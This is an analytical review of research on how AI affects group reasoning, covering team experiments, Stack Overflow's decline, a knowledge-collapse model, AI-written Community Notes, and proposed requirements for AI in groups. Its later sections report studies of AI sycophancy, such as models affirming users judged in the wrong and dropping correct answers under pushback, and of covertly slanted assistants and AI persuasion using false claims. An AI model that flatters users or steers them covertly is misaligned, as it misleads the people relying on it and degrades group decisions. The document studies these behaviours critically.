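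The protocol also had little chance to help with this task. The researchers paired people from the same part of the company where they could, whereas Procter & Gamble's pairs combined two kinds of expertise. Farach and colleagues expect structure to help most when partners know different things and the technology works reliably. Their result is a good reason to test a procedure before imposing it on staff, but it is not evidence against structured discussion in general.

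The same employees later wrote a second document alone. Before writing it, those who had used the protocol received training that presented AI as a "thought partner", while the others learned Copilot's features. The "thought partner" group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the others 17.3, a difference that could be due to chance. The "thought partner" group also had more perfect scores (77% against 62%), but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing how many people had reached the maximum. More than half of the "thought partner" group submitted nothing.

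### Human and AI partners making advertisements

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, combined an online experiment with a real advertising campaign. They recruited 2,234 people in the United States and paired each with either another person or an AI agent running on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report. The agent could send messages, edit text, and choose or generate images, as a human partner could, but it couldn't submit an advertisement. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human, but almost 95% of those with an AI partner worked it out.

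People sent 56% more messages to an AI partner than to a human one. More of these messages were about the task, and fewer were friendly or emotional. People with an AI partner also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, since they could ask the AI to write it.

People with an AI partner submitted an average of 5.8 advertisements each, about 50% more than the 3.8 submitted by each person in a human pair. But a human pair submitted 7.6 in total, more than one person with an AI. The more useful comparison depends on whether a manager cares about output per employee or how much one team can produce in a fixed time.

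The 50% gain also doesn't show that the AI made anyone faster. Ju and Aral acknowledge that they did not test people working alone, and someone without a partner might also have made 5.8 advertisements. In human pairs, both members had to confirm each submission. People paired with the agent could submit without its approval, which probably saved them time. Requiring approval slows a pair down, but it also lets one person stop the other's mistakes.

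Other people rated the advertisements on a seven-point scale. Text made with an AI partner scored 0.32 points higher, but images made with one scored 0.14 points lower. The texts made with AI were also more alike, as Doshi and Hauser found with short stories. Raters were equally likely to say they would click on either group's advertisements.

Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements in a campaign on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. Again, there was no detectable difference between teams with and without AI in how often people clicked, what each click cost or how long people spent reading the report. The 95% confidence interval for clicks is fairly narrow, from about 6% fewer to 4% more for the teams with AI.

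Ju and Aral nevertheless argue that AI helped by improving the text, since advertisements with better text drew more clicks. They put this benefit at about 1%, or 15 extra clicks for every million times an advertisement appeared. Their estimate assumes that better text caused the extra clicks, but they didn't assign text quality at random. Even if they are right, advertisers pay for the whole advertisement, and those made with AI did no better overall.

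Human pairs also made more advertisements when more of their messages were social, while people with an AI partner got better ratings when they kept to the task. People again chose their own style, so those who were good at the work may simply have written different messages. If the pattern is causal, though, habits that people learn from working with an AI could make them worse partners for one another.

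### A research team that couldn't keep up

People can also produce more with AI than their colleagues have time to read. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026), three teams of four AI researchers had 100 minutes to produce a research paper. They could use Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot as they wished. A silent observer sat with each team and recorded what the team did with the AI's output.

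All three teams complained that they couldn't absorb the material fast enough. Members worked in their own AI sessions, which the others couldn't see, and then had to combine the results. One team received a summary that Claude had written for one member, and it was full of acronyms the others didn't understand. Another team decided after about half an hour to design its experiment without AI. Of the 33 uses of AI that observers recorded, the teams accepted one result and modified five. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27.

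Those 27 blanks don't necessarily mean that nobody checked the work. As Sankaran and Banerjee point out, a person can check an answer silently, and a busy observer can miss a decision. Nobody scored the quality of the papers. No team worked without AI, so the difficulties may have come from trying to write a paper in 100 minutes. The researchers also ended the session by asking each team about its most frustrating moment, which invites complaints. The paper's full title says the research "didn't" work, but according to its text, the session doesn't show that AI reduced the quality of the research.

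A single case like this can show that a problem is possible and suggest how it might arise, but it can't show how common the problem is or whether AI caused it. The three teams shared an employer, a deadline and a set of tools, so they are much closer to one observation than to three. The case is still useful because it leads to a testable prediction that, under the same time pressure, teams whose members use private AI sessions will jointly check a smaller share of the AI's output than teams that share a session.

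### More output or better decisions

Suppose an AI system drafts the lung panel's case notes. The panel now handles 30 patients a week instead of 20, but the doctors skim one another's notes to keep up. If the share of right decisions fell from 70% to 60%, the number of right decisions would still rise from 14 to 18 a week. Output per doctor would rise even though the panel's judgment had got worse.

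These field studies measured the quality or quantity of what people made, not whether groups made more correct decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found combinations of people and AI most promising for this kind of creative work. The choice among five ideas at Procter & Gamble comes closest to a group decision, and pairs without AI did best at it. When AI makes ideas easier to produce, more of a team's success depends on choosing between them, so choosing is the step companies most need to test.

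An advertising experiment could fairly easily test whether a pair's joint prediction is better than its members' separate ones, and whether AI widens or narrows that gap. Each member would privately predict which of the pair's advertisements would draw the most clicks, then the pair would discuss the choice with or without AI and make a joint prediction. Running the advertisements would show which predictions were right. The experiment would need hundreds of pairs and a bigger budget than Ju and Aral's campaign, because the advertisements in that campaign drew only about four clicks each.

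## Observational evidence from science, question sites and fact-checking

The teams in the field experiments had at most four members. Science has millions, and researchers cannot assign half of them to work without AI for ten years. To learn how AI affects groups this large, researchers have to study existing records, such as papers, questions and ratings.

An experiment on individuals can also miss harm that everyone shares. If people who use AI stop contributing to a website that everyone relies on, those who don't use AI lose those contributions too, so comparing the two groups won't reveal the loss. But in observational records, people chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have differed from the rest to begin with, so each study needs an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

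### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later accepted by *Nature*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. It used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, the 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI methods. Most of the period came before ChatGPT, so the study is mainly about AI as a tool for analysing data, such as image-classifying networks, rather than chatbots.

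Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. The expected time to lead a project was 7.3 years for junior scientists who used AI and 8.7 years for those who didn't.

Selection could explain much of this, since well-funded laboratories can both afford AI and publish more papers. The study also appears to count scientists as AI users if they have published any AI paper, which favours prolific ones. If AI papers were spread at random at the overall rate of 0.75%, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of having written at least one, and a scientist with three papers only a 2% chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI did not increase their output.

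Hao and colleagues also compared scientists with similar early careers and found that AI users still did better, which they take as evidence that AI itself contributes. But the problem remains, because whether someone counts as an AI user also depends on the papers they write later. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

### Whether science has narrowed

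The researchers measured the range of topics with a program that places each paper in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers, and the gap appeared in over 70% of the 200-plus sub-fields. AI papers clustered where data were plentiful, which suggests that scientists may neglect questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena.

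The comparison shows that AI papers resemble one another more than other papers do, as papers that all used electron microscopes might. It doesn't show that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", as the abstract claims. AI papers are less than 1% of the total, and adding them to the literature doesn't remove any topic unless scientists abandon other work to write them. A better test would be whether whole fields narrowed as AI spread, and narrowed most where it spread fastest.

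Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work were 22% less likely to cite one another when that work used AI. The researchers describe "lonely crowds" of scientists who gather around a popular topic without building on each other's results. A less worrying explanation is that AI papers often provide tools. Two biologists may use the same protein-prediction program, one to study malaria and the other wheat, and have no reason to cite each other. The study's data fit this explanation, because an AI paper and the papers that cite it together cover a slightly wider range of topics than a non-AI paper and those that cite it.

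*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, though this depends on how scientists use it. This is compatible with the narrowing, because each paper could combine ideas in an unusual way while the papers as a group concentrate on the same areas, much as the short stories in Doshi and Hauser's study became individually better but more alike. This study is also observational, so more inventive scientists may have adopted AI sooner.

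### The decline of Stack Overflow

Question sites allow a clearer before-and-after comparison, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on a single day, 30 November 2022. Programmers who had posted their problems on Stack Overflow could now ask ChatGPT in private. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared posts on Stack Overflow with posts on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful.

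Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow. If posts fell by 20% on Stack Overflow and by 4% on the other sites, they would attribute about 16 percentage points of the fall to ChatGPT. The researchers' actual estimate was a fall of 16%, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a later figure of 25%.

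The estimate is right only if all the sites would have changed in the same way without ChatGPT. A slump in hiring that affected only English-speaking programmers would invalidate both comparisons. But the fall was larger for programming languages on which ChatGPT had more training data, which is hard to explain by a general slump.

The decline has since gone much further. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages. By November 2025, new questions were about 80% below the level projected from the two years before ChatGPT. This estimate uses no comparison sites, so it includes the effect of anything else that changed in the three years after ChatGPT's release. Han and colleagues note, however, that Reddit, where people come more to socialise, did not decline in the same way.

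The remaining questions are harder. Among questions about Python, the most popular language on the site, the share of basic questions fell from an average of 33% before ChatGPT to about 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The number of advanced questions probably fell too, though far less than the number of basic ones. If Python's volume also fell by 80%, then only 20 questions were posted for every 100 expected without the decline. About 11 of those 20 were advanced, compared with about 15 of the expected 100.

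These shares depend on a language model's judgment of difficulty. Four people classified 324 questions, and the researchers checked the model against the 124 on which all four agreed. Those were presumably the easiest to classify, so the model may have made more mistakes on the rest. The number of branches and loops in people's code, a separate measure taken across 13 programming languages, also rose, but only by about 5% relative to the earlier trend.

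Han and colleagues didn't study the answers, so harder questions don't necessarily mean a better site. An 80% fall in questions doesn't mean an 80% loss of knowledge either, because many basic questions would have repeated old ones whose answers are still online. The greater danger is with new tools, because nobody has yet answered the basic questions about them. People still ask some of these questions on the site. For example, the share of Python questions about OpenAI's programming interface rose about 19-fold from a very small base.

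### A model of knowledge collapse

AI's help today could leave everyone worse off later if people stop adding to shared knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed, presents a mathematical model of how this could happen.

In the model, a good decision requires both general and specific knowledge. The lung panel needs to know what asbestos does to lungs and whether this patient worked with it. A doctor who investigates a case learns about her patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. She investigates for the patient's sake, because her contribution to general knowledge is too small to benefit her noticeably.

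Suppose doctors then get an AI system that gives good advice on each patient:

1. Investigating a case now improves a doctor's decision less, so she puts less effort into it.
2. The doctors together add less to general knowledge, while some of what they already know goes out of date.
3. The next doctors have less general knowledge, which makes facts about a particular patient less useful to them.
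4. They therefore investigate even less than the doctors before them.

If X is the precision of general knowledge (one divided by the variance of people's error), its value in the next period, X′, is given by

1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. With no effort, X shrinks every period.

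Whether it shrinks to nothing depends on how strongly people respond to incentives, which economists measure as an elasticity. If the elasticity of effort is 4, a 10% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by about a third.

Suppose X is already small and then halves. The effort needed to maintain it falls to about a quarter, because there is less to keep up to date. The reward for effort falls to about 71% of its previous level, because it is proportional to the square root of X. Knowledge then recovers if the elasticity is below 4 and continues to disappear if it is above 4. For example, people's effort falls to half at an elasticity of 2, which is more than enough to maintain X, but to an eighth at an elasticity of 6, which is too little.

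Below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but a society that starts with some knowledge never ends up with none. Above 4, the outcome depends on how much knowledge the society starts with and how accurate the AI is, and beyond a certain accuracy general knowledge vanishes whatever the starting point. In either case, under a further technical condition, improving the AI beyond some point makes people worse off in the long run, even though each person was right to use it.

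Nobody knows whether the real elasticity is above 4, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* criticises the model for depending on a number that nobody has measured. It can't be calculated from the decline of Stack Overflow, because nobody knows how much AI cut the reward for asking questions there. An 80% fall in questions would imply an elasticity of 4 if AI had cut the reward by 33%, but only 2 if it had cut the reward by 55%. Questions are also a poor measure of effort, because a programmer who gets an answer from ChatGPT and then tests it is still making an effort to learn, but leaves no public record.

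The evidence is better for the weaker claim that private AI use reduces public contributions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the Stack Overflow research and a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less in areas that ChatGPT covers well. This supports the second step above, but it doesn't show that people then make worse decisions or reduce their effort further.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also objects to the basic model's assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI that generates useful data, and find that knowledge can still fall to a low level but not to zero. In the basic model, the accuracy of the AI's advice doesn't change as human knowledge disappears, so the collapse doesn't come from AI learning from its own output. If the advice got worse as people contributed less, they would have some reason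 to start investigating again.

The best policy in the model would generally be a temporary moratorium on this kind of AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy, according to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, where Acemoglu and colleagues published the paper. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible, and deliberately making medical advice worse would be hard to defend. Both papers also favour a more practical policy, improving how people pool what they learn, which always makes people better off in the model.

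A single AI system for everyone may not be the best way to pool knowledge. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed what they learn back to people. In their model, replacing specialised local systems with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

### Community Notes

On the social network X, AI has become part of Community Notes, a public fact-checking programme, instead of drawing people away to private chats. Volunteers write short, sourced corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

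Roughly, the algorithm breaks each rating down like this:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

It estimates these quantities from past ratings. Suppose 90 left-leaning people rate a note helpful and 10 right-leaning people rate it unhelpful. The note has 90% support, but the last term explains the split, so its helpfulness score stays low. If both sides rate it helpful, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so the score rises.

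*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes while only people rate them. X accepted the first AI writer that September. By mid-November an AI account was the most prolific contributor, as Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. X labelled the AI's notes as AI-written. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on one post, the AI note had a small advantage. It scored higher in 16% of comparisons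 and the human note in 13%, while 71% were ties.

Raters more often said that the AI's notes cited good sources, and less often that they were argumentative. They marked the two kinds of note as incorrect about equally often. They marked the AI's notes as unnecessary more often (37% against 26% of the relevant ratings), in many cases because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion.

Despite the better ratings, X showed only 13% of the AI's notes to the public, compared with 18% of the human ones, probably because the AI's notes tended to come later. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Later notes get fewer ratings, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

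X has since given successful AI writers earlier access to posts. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the results for June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes and built the Community Writer, the largest AI writer, so they are reporting on their own product. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on the same post and neither deleted their note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

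| Share of the total in June 2026 | Community Writer | All other writers, human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% | 59% |
| Notes shown to the public | 52% | 48% |
| Views of those notes | 55% | 45% |
| Ratings used | 22% | 78% |

By these figures, other writers used nearly four times as many ratings as the Community Writer for each note that reached the public. Ratings are scarce. A note needs about ten to be shown, and more than half of the undecided notes have fewer. The Community Writer saves ratings by predicting which notes will fail. It discards many of these before posting them and can delete others after as few as three ratings. This spares volunteers some work, but a program now makes some of the decisions that the 2025 proposal reserved for people.

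The ratings don't show whether the AI's notes are true. Miller and colleagues cite 2024 research that found 97% of the notes it examined on Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but that was before AI writers joined. The Community Writer uses a model trained on what raters previously found helpful. If raters of all viewpoints share a mistaken belief, the model could learn to repeat it.

AI writing seems to have partly replaced human work, judging by figures from Miller and colleagues, who describe it as an addition. They report that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in about a year, so X now shows 186 notes for every 100 it showed before AI writers arrived. If the Community Writer still produces 52% of those 186, people and other AI systems together write the remaining 89. People therefore seem to write at least a tenth fewer of the notes that reach the public than they did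 before.

AI may not be the reason fewer people are writing notes. The news site Indicator reports that the number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4% and that the community shrank in 2025, when AI writers were active for only the last four months. X could test whether AI is responsible by delaying AI notes on randomly chosen posts and counting how many people write their own. The test would also show which posts people cover and AI misses. In June, 30% of the posts that received a helpful note had no AI proposal, and Miller and colleagues say that human notes often do well on topics that move fast or need nuanced awareness. If people stop writing notes because AI handles most of the other posts, raters will have no notes on these topics to judge.

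## How an AI system must behave for a group to reason better

The successes and failures so far suggest five requirements for an AI system that works with a group. Its confidence should match its accuracy. It should not flatter people or steer them without their knowledge. It should leave them with judgments of their own, and it should disclose its presence and sources. Researchers have mostly tested these requirements on one person at a time, so the consequences for a group are partly inferred.

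### Calibrated honesty

A group needs an AI system to be honest and calibrated in order to decide how much weight the system deserves relative to the group's own members. The system must assert only what its evidence supports and be only as confident as its accuracy warrants.

The AI's confidence must also vary from case to case. If the lung panel's AI is right on 80% of scans and reports 80% confidence on every scan, it is perfectly calibrated, but the doctors can't tell which scans it reads well and which they should settle among themselves.

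An AI's overconfidence misleads people. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) compared people who saw an AI's answers and its confidence with people who saw only its answers. Those who saw its confidence were more likely to follow its wrong answers when it was overconfident, and less likely to follow them when its confidence was accurate.

People often make poor use of good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) told participants that an AI was right about 76% of the time. Their own accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw its answers, about a third of what they could have gained by always following it. Adding explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. The reported statistics imply a small sample of about 27 participants, but *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) also found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched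 to its answer.

Two findings suggest that calibration matters less than it seems. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people practised using an AI's stated confidence to judge whether its answer was right. They learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even for one that stated higher confidence when it was wrong. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people did better when an AI overstated its confidence, presumably because they would otherwise have relied on it too little.

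Neither finding helps a group much. Practice requires prompt feedback, which many panels lack. An exaggerated figure might correct a doctor who distrusts the machine, but a colleague who already trusts it too much will see the same figure and may trust it even more.

Developers can train for calibration by scoring a model on its stated probability as well as on its answer. For example, the penalty could be the squared distance between the probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). A model that is right 65% of the time then receives an average penalty of 0.23 if it states 65%, but 0.32 if it states 95%, so training favours the accurate figure. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, recommend rewarding models for describing their own uncertainty accurately. They work at Google, and their paper reviews research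 and makes proposals but reports no experiment. They acknowledge that current models tend to be overconfident and often misjudge the limits of their own knowledge. Peng and colleagues' theorem shows that even a model that is calibrated on average can be badly wrong on the cases where the panel disagrees with it.

### Resistance to sycophancy

A system resists sycophancy if its answer doesn't depend on what the user hopes to hear. If assistants are sycophantic, each side of a dispute may consult its own, be told it is right, and join the group's discussion less willing to give way.

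In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, selecting only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of these cases.

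They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which others had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with one of two chatbots.

| Experiment | People | Rise in feeling "in the right" with the flattering AI | Fall in willingness to repair the relationship |
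|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% | 10% |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, but still clear. Neither the tone nor the supposed author of the reply changed it. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattering replies, compared with 75% after critical ones. If two people were both partly at fault and wrote to each other at these rates, both would apologise or admit fault in 25% of disputes after flattering replies and 56% after critical ones.

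The main weakness is that every participant got either approval or disapproval, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often took neutrality as approval. They also studied only one side of each conflict, so the idea that two flattering assistants harden a dispute remains an inference.

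*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, indicates that advice from an ordinary, mildly sycophantic model made people's choices less polarised, even though extra sycophancy pushed towards polarisation. Only 2.4% of the experts surveyed had predicted both results. Ordinary advice presumably contains enough information from the other side to outweigh some flattery. The ordinary model was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 others from eight companies, so AI systems may harden disputes mainly when they are unusually flattering.

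A sycophantic system can also mislead people without praising them, through the examples it chooses. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "each number is two more than the last". A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them more sets over three rounds.

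| How the chatbot chose the next numbers | Share of people who found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers, whatever the person guessed | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| As it liked, with instructions to praise the person | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| As it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

A set such as 8, 10, 12 fits the narrow guess and the true rule equally well, so it can't tell them apart. Batista and Griffiths show that this misleads even a perfectly rational person. Let p(h | d₀) be her belief in each rule h after the first numbers, d₀. She picks a guess h* in proportion to those beliefs, and the chatbot produces new numbers d₁ to fit h*. If she takes d₁ for independent evidence, then on average

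E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Across many such people, each rule keeps the same share of believers, so the population gets no closer to the truth. But each person becomes surer of whichever rule she happened to guess.

The ordinary chatbot may have chosen fitting examples because that seemed a natural way to play the game, rather than because its training favored pleasing people, but the result for the player is the same.

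Developers can test for sycophancy by measuring how often a model endorses bad behaviour, as Cheng and colleagues did, or by objecting to its correct answers and seeing whether it abandons them. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which models gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. For groups, a better test is to describe the same problem from each side and compare the advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* used a similar test, sending every model 60 opening messages that presented each of 30 tasks from two opposing leanings.

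Flattery is harder to train out of a model because users like it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated the flattering replies as better and were about 13% more willing to return to the AI that wrote them. A developer that trains its models on users' immediate ratings will therefore tend to reward flattery, even though it should remove it.

### A panel with three assistants

Suppose three doctors from the lung panel each ask an assistant about a patient before they meet. Without its help, each doctor is right for 64% of patients and their errors are independent, so their majority vote would be right for about 70%.

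If the assistants are sycophantic, each one agrees with whatever its doctor already thinks. No vote changes, so the majority is still right 70% of the time. But each doctor believes that she has had an independent opinion from a system that is right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, her confidence rises to

(0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 × 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.20) = 0.88

All three now arrive 88% sure of views that are right 64% of the time.

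The harm comes during the discussion. Suppose two of the doctors think the patient doesn't have cancer, and the chest physician mentions the asbestos, a fact three times as likely if the patient has cancer as if he doesn't. If the two doctors had been 64% sure there was no cancer, their confidence would fall to 37% and they would vote for the biopsy. If flattery had made them 88% sure, their confidence would fall only to 70% and they would still vote against it, even though the panel had shared the fact it needed.

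Now suppose that all three assistants run on one calibrated system, which is also right 80% of the time. Its confidence is 95% on half the patients and 65% on the other half. When it is 95% confident, the panel should follow it even against all three doctors. When it is 65% confident, its answer is worth about as much as one doctor's. The panel should then follow the doctors if they all agree and the system if they are split, and the panel will be right on 71% of these patients.

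| What the panel does | Share of patients it gets right |
|---|---|
| Votes without assistants | 70% |
| Votes after flattering advice | 70% |
| Always follows an AI that claims 95% on every patient | 80% |
| Gets calibrated advice, then votes | 80% |
| Records its own votes first, then counts the calibrated advice once | 83% |

The last two rows use the same doctors and the same system. If each doctor hears the advice before she votes, she will adopt it even when the system gives 65%, because it is slightly more reliable than she is. All three votes then repeat the system's answer, and the panel loses the doctors' separate opinions.

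The example assumes that the system's errors are unrelated to the doctors' and that the doctors do equally well on both kinds of patient. In practice, people and machines often make mistakes on the same cases, so the gain would probably be smaller than the example's rise from 80% to 83%.

### No covert steering

An AI steers a group covertly if it moves members towards a conclusion by means they can't see, such as how it selects, orders or words the facts. If everyone prepares for a meeting with the same slanted assistant, the members may arrive with similar views and mistake this for independent agreement.

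In an early demonstration, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

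People who wrote about whether social media is good for society with an assistant that favoured one side were about twice as likely to argue that side as people who wrote unaided. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, so they weren't just accepting text to finish quickly. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media thought that it is good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant. Only 10% of those who agreed with their assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

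The slant was deliberate and strong, and the experiment covered one topic with a model that is now old. But in two later experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* again found that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The suggestions also had more influence than ready-made arguments for the same position, perhaps because people had adopted the words as their own.

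Current models can also argue more persuasively than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

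The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

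These were private conversations between strangers. In a group, other members might have caught some of the errors. The AI's effect on people's opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers surveyed them again five to ten months later. But a panel that votes at the end of its meeting would vote before the effect had time to fade.

The same research suggests that developers could limit an AI member to messages of human length and speed. They could also have outside raters label the direction of a writing assistant's suggestions, as Jakesch and colleagues did to check that their assistant favored the intended side. Neither safeguard would catch a system that makes only fair statements but keeps raising one side's facts first. Auditors would have to compare many whole discussions to find that kind of steering.

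### Independent and varied judgment

A system protects independent judgment if members record their own views before its answer can influence them. It protects variety if it doesn't give everyone the same ideas in the same words. Without these protections, members' errors become more correlated, so averaging cancels out less of the error.

An AI can still influence people after they have given their own answers. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had participants judge whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then showed them a biased AI's answer. People changed their own answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and only 0.3% of the time when it agreed. A group that keeps only the final answers would therefore take on much of the AI's bias. Keeping the first answers as well lets the group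 see how far the AI moved its members and pool the judgments they made before seeing its answer.

The answers people give before seeing the AI's are more useful to the group than to the people who give them. In the clinical trial in *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors who gave their own opinion first did no better than those who saw the AI's first. No trial described so far has randomly assigned whole panels to record their votes before or after seeing an AI's advice. Such a trial would be fairly easy to run.

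Developers can make answers more varied by changing a model's instructions, a method that proved reliable in the dispute over the "artificial hivemind", or by combining models that make different errors, as Aitchison and colleagues did for forecasts. Marchal and colleagues warn that agents trained on overlapping data for similar goals may come to frame problems in the same ways. Answers that are worded differently can still share a mistake, so a test of variety should also check whether they are wrong on different cases.

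An assistant can also prompt people to think before it offers anything. Marchal and colleagues distinguish scaffolding people's reasoning from substituting for it. If a user has written notes for an essay, a system that substitutes for her reasoning offers to turn them into a finished text, while one that scaffolds it might ask what she thinks of the structure. In the lung panel, a scaffolding assistant would ask the chest physician what she knows about the patient that isn't on the scan. If the assistant wrote her recommendation instead, the asbestos might never come up.

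*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) gives its assistant unusually strict rules. The assistant may not argue for or against a policy, praise or criticise the user's position, or try to make the user less extreme. These rules guard against both flattery and steering.

There is little evidence that such prompts improve a group's decisions. The closest support comes from Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' experiments on breaking problems down, but no AI gave those instructions and the result was fragile. Marchal and colleagues propose testing whether a model notices and respectfully challenges a false assumption in a user's question. They also want studies that follow users over time, because any loss of skill may take years to appear.

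### Disclosure of the AI and its sources

Members should know when an AI is taking part, what it contributed and where its information came from. They can't rely on spotting it themselves, because in Yan and colleagues' experiments with undisclosed AI teammates, people identified the AI members hardly better than by guessing. If three doctors on a panel make the same point, the panel needs to know whether they each found it separately or all got it from one AI system.

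Telling people that an AI wrote a message does little to protect them from a bad argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found that labels did not make messages less persuasive (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a flattering reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

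Labels seem to work better on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labeling an AI-generated image reduced belief in the claim the image implied, by 0.21 standard deviations in one and 0.25 in the other. The difference between pictures and arguments makes sense because the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, but a picture is evidence only if a camera took it.

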